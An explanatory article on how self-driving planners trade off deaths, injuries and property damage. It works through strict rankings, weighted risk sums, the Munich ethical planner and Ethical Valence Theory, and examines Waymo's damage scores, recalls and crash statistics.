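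Fixed cut-offs mostly avoid the problem. Halder and colleagues round violations to set steps, and Wongpiromsarn treats every trajectory below a rule's threshold as equally good. Some arbitrary results remain. With steps of 50 joules, 299 and 301 joules can still fall into different steps, and above Wongpiromsarn's threshold a difference of one joule can still decide the ranking. But the shopfront would be safe in most cases, which is a clear improvement on strictly ranking the raw scores.

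Strictness can also spoil ordinary driving. In an example from Wongpiromsarn's paper on risk-aware rulebooks, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches people on the pavement 25 metres ahead, and one of them might step into the road. The car can carry on, slow down gently, brake to a complete stop or move over by a metre. Stopping and moving over both eliminate the danger. Because lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort, a car that tolerates no risk of a collision and no departure from its lane would make an emergency stop every time it passed people in this way. Without changing the rules or their order, the designers can make the car move over instead by accepting a departure of one metre, or make it carry on or slow down by measuring and limiting the collision risk in other ways.

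### Moral choices inside the scores

nuTonomy's suggested score measures harm by kinetic energy, which is proportional to mass. At the same impact speed, a child weighing 20 kg receives about a quarter of the energy that an adult weighing 80 kg does. A car that followed this score and had to hit one of them would hit the child, even if no engineer intended this and the software never estimated anyone's age. This result would be hard to reconcile with the German Commission's ban on distinguishing people by age or physical constitution.

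*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing self-driving software, adds the energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian gains. Both amounts grow with the pedestrian's weight, so the bias remains. Scoring only the impact speed would remove the bias, but would ignore that a collision an adult survives may kill a small child.

An energy score also puts deaths and injuries on one scale. Hitting one person at 40 km/h transfers as much energy as hitting four people of the same weight at 20 km/h, so the two count as equally bad. The score is therefore a weighted sum inside the top rank of an order that is supposed to be strict. To rank lives strictly above injuries, as Goodall's rules do if read strictly, engineers would need separate scores for deaths and injuries. That would require the kind of injury prediction that Gerdes and Thornton doubted a car could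 make.

Milder rules raise the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and found that they could reasonably score a car's clearance from other vehicles by its worst moment or by the sum of all its violations. A car that passes one vehicle a metre too close scores 1 either way. A car that passes five vehicles, each 40 centimetres too close, scores 0.4 by the worst moment and 2 by the sum. Many small risks are therefore better than one larger risk under the worst-moment score, but worse under the sum. The clearance rule's priority does not help decide which score is right.

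## Planners that weigh risk: a small chance of death against certain damage

An autonomous vehicle has to choose between manoeuvres whose outcomes are uncertain. If it strictly ranks harms, it compares the risk of death first and considers injuries and then property only to break ties. Two manoeuvres hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death, so the car may never consider injuries or property at all. Engineers can avoid this by adding up the risks, weighted by a monetary value for each kind of harm, or by keeping the ranking but having the car ignore very small differences in the risk of death.

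### A pedestrian, a parked car and three ways to decide

Suppose a pedestrian may be about to step off the kerb. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian with probability p. A hit kills the pedestrian in 5% of cases and injures them in the rest. If the car steers into an empty parked car instead, it certainly causes $12,000 of damage, with a 1% chance of injuring somebody and a 0.01% chance of killing them. The planner counts a death as $13 million and an injury as $150,000. These numbers are invented, but the value of a death is close to the official US figure.

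The expected cost of each manoeuvre is then:

Braking: p × (0.05 × 13,000,000 + 0.95 × 150,000) = p × 792,500

Steering: 12,000 + 0.01 × 150,000 + 0.0001 × 13,000,000 = 14,800

| p | Chance of death if braking | Expected cost of braking | Strict ranking | Ranking that ignores differences below 0.01% | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | $15,850 | Steer | Steer | Steer |
| 1% | 0.05% | $7,925 | Steer | Steer | Brake |
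| 0.3% | 0.015% | $2,378 | Steer | Brake | Brake |

In the last row, the car steers under the strict ranking because steering has a 0.01% chance of killing somebody and braking has a 0.015% chance. With the tolerance, the difference of 0.005 percentage points counts as a tie, so the car compares injuries. It brakes because braking has a 0.285% chance of injuring somebody and steering has a 1% chance. In general, the car steers once p exceeds 0.2% under the strict ranking, 0.4% with the tolerance and 1.87% under the weighted sum.

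The strict ranking looks bad at p = 0.3%. If cars faced this choice 20,000 times and always steered, they would prevent one death, injure 143 more people and do $240 million of damage. At p = 1%, the weighted sum needs defending instead. Always steering would then prevent one death in every 2,500 cases, while causing $30 million of damage to cars and about one extra injury. A highway agency would probably spend the $30 million elsewhere and save more lives with it. But the pedestrian could fairly object to a greater risk of dying to save someone else's insurer the cost of repairs.

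### The price of a life

Economists call the $13 million figure the value of a statistical life, the amount worth spending on small safety improvements for many people to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The choice of year can change what the car does. At p = 2%, a car using the weighted sum would brake with the department's 2014 figure of $9.4 million but steer with the 2025 figure, if the repair bill stayed the same.

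Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, warns against using the $9.4 million figure when somebody's death is fairly certain. Nobody consults it before deciding whether to rescue trapped miners, and it doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that sum. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A car programmed this way would act much like a strict ranking in an emergency and like a weighted sum in ordinary driving, which is roughly what most people seem to want. An odd side effect is that the car could choose an option that kills more people on average. If a certain death counted as, say, four times as bad as a 50% chance of death, the car would expose three people to a 50% chance each, with 1.5 deaths on average, rather than let one person die for certain.

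### How a tolerance leads to a circle

Ignoring small differences in the risk of death causes the same problem as ignoring small differences in impact energy. For instance, the worked example at p = 0.3% could include a third manoeuvre, swerving into the oncoming lane, where a crash is unlikely but often fatal.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of death | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the parked car | 0.010% | 1% |
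| Brake | 0.015% | 0.285% |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.022% | 0.1% |

Braking beats steering because the two tie on deaths and braking injures fewer people. Swerving beats braking for the same reason. But steering beats swerving because its chance of death is 0.012 points lower, which is more than the tolerance. If the planner goes through the list and keeps the better of each pair, it ends up with whichever manoeuvre it checks last.

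One remedy is to find the lowest risk of death among all the options, keep every option within 0.01 percentage points of it, and choose the one with the fewest injuries. This rule always gives an answer, which here is to brake. But if a lorry blocks the way to the parked car, the lowest risk of death becomes 0.015%, swerving falls within the tolerance, and the car swerves instead. Its choice changes because it lost an option it would not have chosen anyway. Fixed steps avoid this problem, but they give arbitrary results near the edge of each step.

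If a fleet tolerated any risk of death up to one in 10,000 and faced a million such choices a year, it could cause up to 100 extra deaths in that year. The tolerance for everyday driving would therefore have to be far smaller than the one for emergencies.

### Goodall's case for risk management and Google's patent

Goodall argues that engineers should treat these choices as risk management, multiplying the magnitude of each possible harm by its probability, as in the 2014 formula. Unlike the bystander in the trolley problem, who must choose who dies and has two options with certain outcomes, a car has many options and uncertain information. It may estimate a 90% probability that it has detected a pedestrian, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear.

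A car with strict rules can behave dangerously under such uncertainty. In Goodall's example, a car with Gerdes and Thornton's rules is about to hit another vehicle. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding the collision, even though slowing down would make the collision much milder. Rules can also conflict and leave the car without a recommended action, whereas a risk calculation always produces one. After a crash, investigators can look up the probabilities and magnitudes the car used in that calculation and change them.

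Goodall illustrates the method with a patent that Google received in 2015, *Consideration of Risks in Active Sensing for an Autonomous Vehicle*. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see whether the light is red or the truck has broken down. The patent lists what might go wrong if it did:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
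|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| It loses the camera information from its current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| It loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
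| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The four crash risks add up to 6.5 and the lost information adds 1.5, so a car that isn't planning to turn right should move if a view of the light is worth more than 8. If the car is planning to turn right, the total is 58, nearly all of it from the turn.

Goodall notes that these magnitudes are only examples, which Google may never have used, but they show the trade-offs designers accept when they use a weighted sum. Spoiling a right turn counts as much as a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. In the worked example, hitting a pedestrian costs $792,500 on average, so spoiling the turn would cost about $400. That equals about 30 hours of one person's time at $13.30 an hour, which Goodall cites as the official value of travel time. Somebody has to check such ratios, because an unreasonable trade-off is hard to notice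 when each number is considered separately.

Goodall also sees problems that better numbers wouldn't fix. In another patent, a car driving between a truck and a small car on a freeway moves away from the truck, because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this shifts some crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it. An automated car might likewise keep a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because they do more damage in a crash, and so hit small, cheap cars more often. If people on low incomes drive most of those cars, they would be hit more often because of a rule that aimed only at safety.

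### The Munich planner

The most complete attempt to build fairness into the calculation comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many trajectories and calculates the risk each one creates for every road user nearby. This risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where other road users may go.

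For the harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. If it hits a parked car of the same mass at that speed, each car's speed changes by 18 km/h.

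A second formula turns the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which side of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability that a person's worst injury reaches at least grade 3 on a standard medical scale that runs to 6. A 30% chance of a serious but survivable injury therefore scores the same as a 30% chance of death, so the planner merges saving lives and avoiding injuries into one value. Geisslinger and colleagues did this on purpose, because they didn't want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

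It then combines four principles in a weighted sum:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk of everyone involved.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between their risks.
- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores it completely.

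The first three can all disagree, as in this invented choice between three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Cyclist: probability × harm | Passenger: probability × harm | Average risk | Difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| B | 2% × 0.6 = 0.012 | 6% × 0.2 = 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10% × 0.3 = 0.030 | 10% × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.3 |

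The Bayes principle favours A, equality favours B and maximin favours C. The planner's choice therefore depends on how much weight each principle gets, and those weights must be set in a defensible way. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took them from an online survey, in which the Bayes principle received slightly more than half the weight.

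Geisslinger ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous, and added up the harm from all the crashes. The "selfish" planner in the table minimises only its own car's risk, and the baseline planner doesn't factor in risk.

| Planner | Harm in the autonomous car | Harm to everyone else | Pedestrians' and cyclists' part of that | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
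| All three principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half and raised harm to its own occupants by about 6%, while total harm hardly changed. That is a good trade, but the evidence for it is limited. In the 2022 paper, which gave all the principles equal weight, the combined planner lowered the highest risks to people outside the car, but the harm they suffered in simulated crashes was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to the small number of crashes.

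A planner that followed the maximin principle, basing its choices only on the worst possible harm, did almost as badly as one that ignored risk altogether. This result is the most relevant to strict rankings because maximin, like a ranking that always puts deaths first, lets a very unlikely disaster outweigh a likely moderate harm.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If any trajectories stay below this limit, the planner must choose one of them. If none do, it ignores comfort and progress and only minimises risk. In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with oncoming trucks. The car overtook when there was no limit, but stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million. To do so it had to plan two seconds ahead, because with only one second it couldn't detect the danger in time.

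Across the 2,000 scenarios, a risk limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. That 21% reduction is about ten times the gain from replacing the selfish planner with the combined one, so the amount of risk the car accepted mattered more than how it distributed that risk. A stricter limit of one in a million raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that this increase is an artefact of the simulation, in which other road users never react and will drive into a car that slows down.

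For the same reason, Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility principle. It is also the most contestable of the four, because it would give less weight to a child who broke a rule by running into the road. Geisslinger also didn't run the planner in a real vehicle. The selfish and fair versions usually drove so similarly that a person watching a single scenario could hardly tell them apart. An inspector would therefore need the code or thousands of simulated crashes to catch a manufacturer favouring its own customers.

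The planner soon drew criticism, including a published comment by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. The second point is true, but designers combine principles because each one fails on its own.

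Tolksdorf and colleagues rightly add that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own viewpoint, although a driver with the car in their blind spot has much less information about what it will do than the planner has. Tolksdorf and colleagues also write that the planner ignores differences in severity between the parties. This seems wrong, because its harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values. In their own tests, a planner that minimised only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put its own occupants in so much danger.

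### Ethical Valence Theory: grading people as well as harms

The Munich planner gives everyone's risk the same weight, except for people who caused the danger. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) lets designers rank people as well. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be hurt by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how strongly society wants them protected. A "moral profile" then sets how the car balances its passengers' claims against those of people outside.

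The 2020 version uses this method only when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic rule. Harm is again the change in speed, multiplied by a factor for how vulnerable the person is. Evans and colleagues treat a risk as severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold taken from crash research:

| Collision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 25 km/h |
| Vehicle, front | 28 km/h |
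| Vehicle, rear | 38 km/h |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 20 km/h |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 23 km/h |

Under the "risk-averse altruism" profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to its passengers isn't severe. Under the "threshold egoism" profile, it protects its passengers as long as the risk to people with a higher valence isn't severe.

In their example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle on the left, a pedestrian under 18 straight ahead, or a wall on the right. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers the lowest. At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall, because its passengers can survive the crash without severe injury, and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

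At 54 km/h the choices reverse. Hitting the wall would now put the passengers in severe danger, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian instead. The egoistic car hits the wall because the pedestrian is also in severe danger. The altruistic car thus protects the young pedestrian in the milder crash but hits them in the one that could easily kill them. It also switches abruptly. It hits the wall if it would reach it at 27 km/h, but hits the pedestrian if it would reach the wall at 29 km/h, although the danger to its passengers is nearly the same.

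The valences in the example rank people partly by age, which German and EU rules forbid when lives are at stake. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that under the German Ethics Commission's rules, valences could distinguish people by little except the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian. They defend valences as a way for the public to influence what cars do, but the public may want distinctions that the law has good reason to prohibit.

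*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to ordinary driving, where the valence increases the penalty for coming close to a person, so the car slows down or keeps more distance before any dilemma arises. This is a better use of the method, because it gives a cyclist more room without sacrificing anyone. For unavoidable crashes, the paper adds a profile inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which reduces the largest expected harm as long as nobody else's rises above a danger threshold. Under that profile, the car must keep to the traffic code and may not endanger people uninvolved in the emergency. Evans and colleagues suggest that it should never use the pavement, which would prevent it from steering into many garden fences.

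### How well speed predicts injury

All these planners depend on estimating injuries before a crash, which Gerdes and Thornton doubted a car could do. On average, impact speed is a good guide to how severe injuries will be. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* cites a British study of 108 pedestrian crashes in which 11% of the injuries at impact speeds of 50 to 60 km/h were fatal. This is close to the risk of death that other research gives for a 40-year-old hit at 60 km/h.

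Outcomes vary much more between individual crashes. They depend on the pedestrian's age and on the height of the car's bonnet, which determines where the body is struck. Goodall notes that a drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one in the same crash. The vehicle thresholds that Evans and colleagues use are based on belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, so they may be too high for an older passenger in the back seat.

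The crash records are also biased. In the data behind the Munich planner, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than one on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's seat is often empty. Without a correction, the planner would have favored impacts on the passenger's side, so Geisslinger and colleagues treated the two sides as equal.

In the worked example, the decision to steer depends more on the injury estimate than on the value of a life, although the value of a life gets more attention. If a hit kills in 3% of cases instead of 5%, a planner using the weighted sum steers only when p exceeds 2.8%. If a hit kills in 10% of cases, the limit falls to 1.0%. Changing the value of a life from the 2014 figure to the 2025 one moves the limit much less, from 2.4% to 1.8%.

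Current models are probably precise enough to separate a crash at 20 km/h from one at 50 km/h, or hitting a hedge from hitting a tree at speed, and most real choices need no more precision than that. They aren't precise enough to support a strict ranking when the decision depends on whether the chance of death is 0.010% or 0.015%.

### Property at zero

Most of these planners leave out property damage. The Munich planner estimates only personal injury, on the ground that people clearly come first, and Geisslinger says it accounts for property only to the extent that damage and injury occur together. The planner also ignores animals. Evans and colleagues set the harm to the wall at zero in their example, and say the same would apply to a tree or a monument. The steering system in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* rates a crash into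 a barrier by how far the front of the car would crumple, and treats more than 59 cm as dangerous for the people inside. Google's list has no separate entry for damage to vehicles or objects.

Leaving property out has much the same effect as ranking it strictly below people. In the worked example, a planner using the weighted sum steers once p exceeds 1.87%. Without the $12,000 repair bill, it steers once p exceeds 0.35%, which is close to the two rankings' thresholds of 0.2% and 0.4%.

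When the risks to people are equal, a strict ranking would compare the property damage, but a planner that ignores property can't. This hardly matters in normal driving, because the Munich planner rejects any trajectory that hits something if it has one that doesn't. But when a crash is unavoidable, the planner doesn't favor hitting a hedge over hitting a row of parked motorcycles.

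## Waymo's damage scores and crash record

Most research planners don't account for property, but Waymo's robotaxis estimate how much damage hitting an object would do. One of these estimates became public after an empty Waymo drove into a wooden utility pole on 21 May 2024 while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars for a software and map update and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). It had already finished the update when it filed the report.

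### A pole in a Phoenix alley

The car was on its way to pick up a passenger. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, reported that poles lined both sides of the alley at road level rather than on a kerb, and that the car hit one at 8 mph (13 km/h). The crash injured nobody. Waymo told the regulator that the car had "some damage", but Valdes-Dapena (2024), in *Waymo recalls driverless cars*, called the damage severe.

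According to Waymo, a car could hit a pole in this way if four conditions coincided:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The car's perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over next to it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

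An error like this in a pole's damage score usually goes unnoticed where there are kerbs, because a car that stays on the road never reaches a pole behind the kerb, whatever its score. In an alley paved from wall to wall, the car depends much more on the score to avoid a pole.

By 6 June, Waymo had changed the software to respond better to poles and added hard road edges to its maps near poles. The software change matters more in the long run, because the map edges protect the car only from poles that somebody has mapped, not from a post put up yesterday.

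The report shows that a deployed system gives objects graded damage scores during perception, before the planner compares trajectories. A planner that ranked lives, injuries and property perfectly could still have hit the pole if perception had scored it as nearly harmless. No people were involved, so the available trajectories tied on deaths and injuries. The car should have chosen between them by property damage, but it measured that damage wrongly.

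Waymo didn't explain how it sets the scores. Engineers might assign one to each type of object, or a neural network might learn them from examples. "Damage" could mean damage to the car, to the object or to people. The report also doesn't describe how the planner weighs a score against the risk of injuring someone, and it lists the cause of the defect only as "NR" (not reported).

Another unknown is whether the score depends on speed. It should, because a car has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 40 mph as at 8 mph. Hitting a pole can dent the car at 8 mph and kill its passengers at 40, so a single score for all poles would be badly wrong at one speed or the other.

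It is also hard to understand how the low score got through Waymo's reviews, simulations and road tests. Utility poles are among the most common objects beside American roads, and Waymo had run a public service in Phoenix since 2020. Waymo told reporters that it had filed the recall voluntarily "to address a mapping and software issue" and had already updated the whole fleet. Gizmodo noted that the statement didn't elaborate on the damage score. The rarity of the four conditions may partly explain why the error was missed. If so, kerbs and maps had also kept testers from noticing that the score was wrong.

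### Plastic bags and the car behind

Waymo could avoid low scores altogether by having its cars treat every object as solid, but the cars would then brake for plastic bags and dead leaves, and braking can be more dangerous than hitting them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with another car 15 metres behind, when a plastic bag blows across the road. The first car brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the first car slows at only 3 m/s², the driver behind has enough room to stop.

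The ranking of the three values forbids risking an injury to save a bag, but the car can apply it only if it correctly classifies the bag as harmless. If the damage score is too high, the car can injure people by avoiding a harmless object, and if the score is too low, the car can be wrecked by hitting a dangerous one. Many objects are hard to score because their contents are hidden from the camera, such as a cardboard box that may be empty or full of tiles. With a graded score, the car could slow gently for the box or change lanes if the next one is clear, and reserve hard braking for objects that are probably dangerous.

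Under a strict ranking, hitting a pole could be the right choice for an empty car rolling towards it at 8 mph with a motorcyclist close behind, because braking hard puts the rider at risk while hitting the pole damages only property. Waymo reported no other road users in the Phoenix crash, so this reasoning doesn't justify that crash.

Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's driverless record through March 2026. Waymo reports 73 of these crashes over 220.6 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 139 over the same distance. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

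Needless braking might explain some of the crashes in which driverless vehicles are hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examined, driverless vehicles from all operators hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If automated vehicles get hit more often because they brake abruptly, that ratio makes them look better than they are. The analysis found no sign of this, as automated vehicles were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact (52% against 65%). But this is weak evidence, because a car that brakes sharply for a bag may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

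*Rise of the machines* found more reassuringly that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference. If Waymos do brake needlessly, it probably doesn't make them more likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind. NHTSA also spent almost a year investigating rear-end collisions involving another robotaxi developer, Zoox, before closing the case in March 2025 (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025).

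### Chains, gates and construction zones

NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the car hit the pole, after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. It wrote in a letter that June, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Many of these objects were chains and gates. The agency cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None injured anyone. Waymo updated its software between 7 November and 26 December 2024 and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles the following May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The company attributed the collisions to how its cars detected or responded to the barriers. It didn't mention damage scores, so the fault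 may have been different from the one in Phoenix.

The agency closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the recalls, as The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported. It had found 109 reports of crashes, only one involving an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The update made collisions with barriers less likely but didn't end them. That same month in Los Angeles, a Waymo stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then crept forward and touched it, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA.

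Two recalls in 2026 involved more dangerous hazards. In April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars drove, to keep them away from flooded high-speed roads. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves, but left their response to deep water to be fixed later.

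The other recall is the closest public example of a ranking error. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The company suspended freeway driving and updated 3,871 vehicles to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards".

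So Waymo's software ranks some hazards above others, and the company can change the ranking across its fleet within weeks. The report doesn't name the other hazards or give the order before or after the change. If one of them was debris on the road, for instance, a car could have avoided damage to itself by entering a lane where people were working. A regulator would need to see the whole list to check whether people came before property.

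### Injuries and property damage across the fleet

A recall shows that a fault exists, but judging how much such faults matter requires mileage data. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

The best independent study, *Rise of the machines*, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers at IIHS read Waymo's crash reports and kept the 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They compared these with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The table shows how many crashes would be expected over Waymo's mileage at the human rates.

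| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 43 | 118 | −63% |
| Injury | 14 | 74 | −81% |
| Death | 0 | 1.1 | Too few to compare |
| Unknown, but probably not fatal | 7 | 10 | −28% |

Injury crashes fell more than crashes that only damaged property. Empty cars explain much of the difference, so it does not show that the software puts people first. Nobody was aboard the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which somebody was aboard.

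If crashes of unknown severity count as injury crashes, injury crashes fell by 75% and damage-only crashes by 63%. If the empty cars had also carried passengers, and their crashes had injured people as often as those of the occupied cars, a rough calculation gives reductions of about 65% for injury crashes and 70% for damage-only crashes. There were too few crashes to treat that difference as real.

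*Where ADS Crashes Differ* has more data on this point and finds that part of the gap remains when the driverless vehicle is occupied. Among the more serious crashes of all operators' driverless vehicles, 44% injured somebody when the vehicle was occupied and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles. But occupied robotaxis may travel on different roads and at different times from empty ones.

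Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In September 2026, Waymo reported that across 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The size of these reductions depends on the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS paper *Rise of the machines* puts it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes that nobody reported, about a third of the total, and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines* counts only police-reported crashes and includes quieter areas around the bay. It also leaves out of Waymo's count minor injuries that people would probably not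 have reported, which lowers Waymo's rate from 0.70 to 0.31. The reduction in the city is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the paper's. Both methods support the conclusion that Waymos injure fewer people per mile.

Property damage is harder to compare. Waymo leaves crashes with only property damage out of its headline results because the damage is often minor and quick to repair, though it publishes a comparison in its data files. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported to the government changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report collisions this minor, and official estimates suggest that they fail to report about 60% of crashes that damage only property.

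Insurance claims avoid part of this problem, because the owner of a damaged car or fence has a financial reason to file one. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims from human drivers. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. Those percentages are based on nine property claims and two injury claims. One more injury claim would have lowered the injury reduction to 88%, so the study doesn't show that injury claims fell more than property claims. Liability claims also exclude damage to Waymo's own cars, which was the main damage in the Phoenix crash.

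Deaths are still too rare to assess separately. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crash in 50 million miles. At the national rate that Scanlon and colleagues cite, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles. Waymos have been in at least one fatal crash since the IIHS study period, the San Francisco pile-up in which an SUV hit a line of waiting cars. The result is clearer when deaths and serious injuries are combined. Waymos were in about three such crashes through March 2026, compared with the roughly 50 that Waymo would expect from human drivers.

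Injuries and property damage therefore appear to have fallen together, with serious injuries falling most. This pattern would be expected from a car that avoids crashes, since avoiding a crash prevents both kinds of harm. Waymo didn't have to sacrifice property on any noticeable scale to protect people.

Waymo's lower crash rate compared with human drivers doesn't mean its cars are as safe as they could be, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). He also said that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

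### Choices that crash totals can't reveal

Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes over 270 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. Suppose cars in such a fleet had to choose between hitting a person and hitting a fence once every 10 million miles, and always hit the person. That would add 27 injury crashes. If none of them were already in the total, the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 79%, a change few people would notice.

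The individual crash reports don't help much either. They leave out the trajectories the car rejected, as does the accident data that German law requires. Operators write the descriptions, and their wording can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text.

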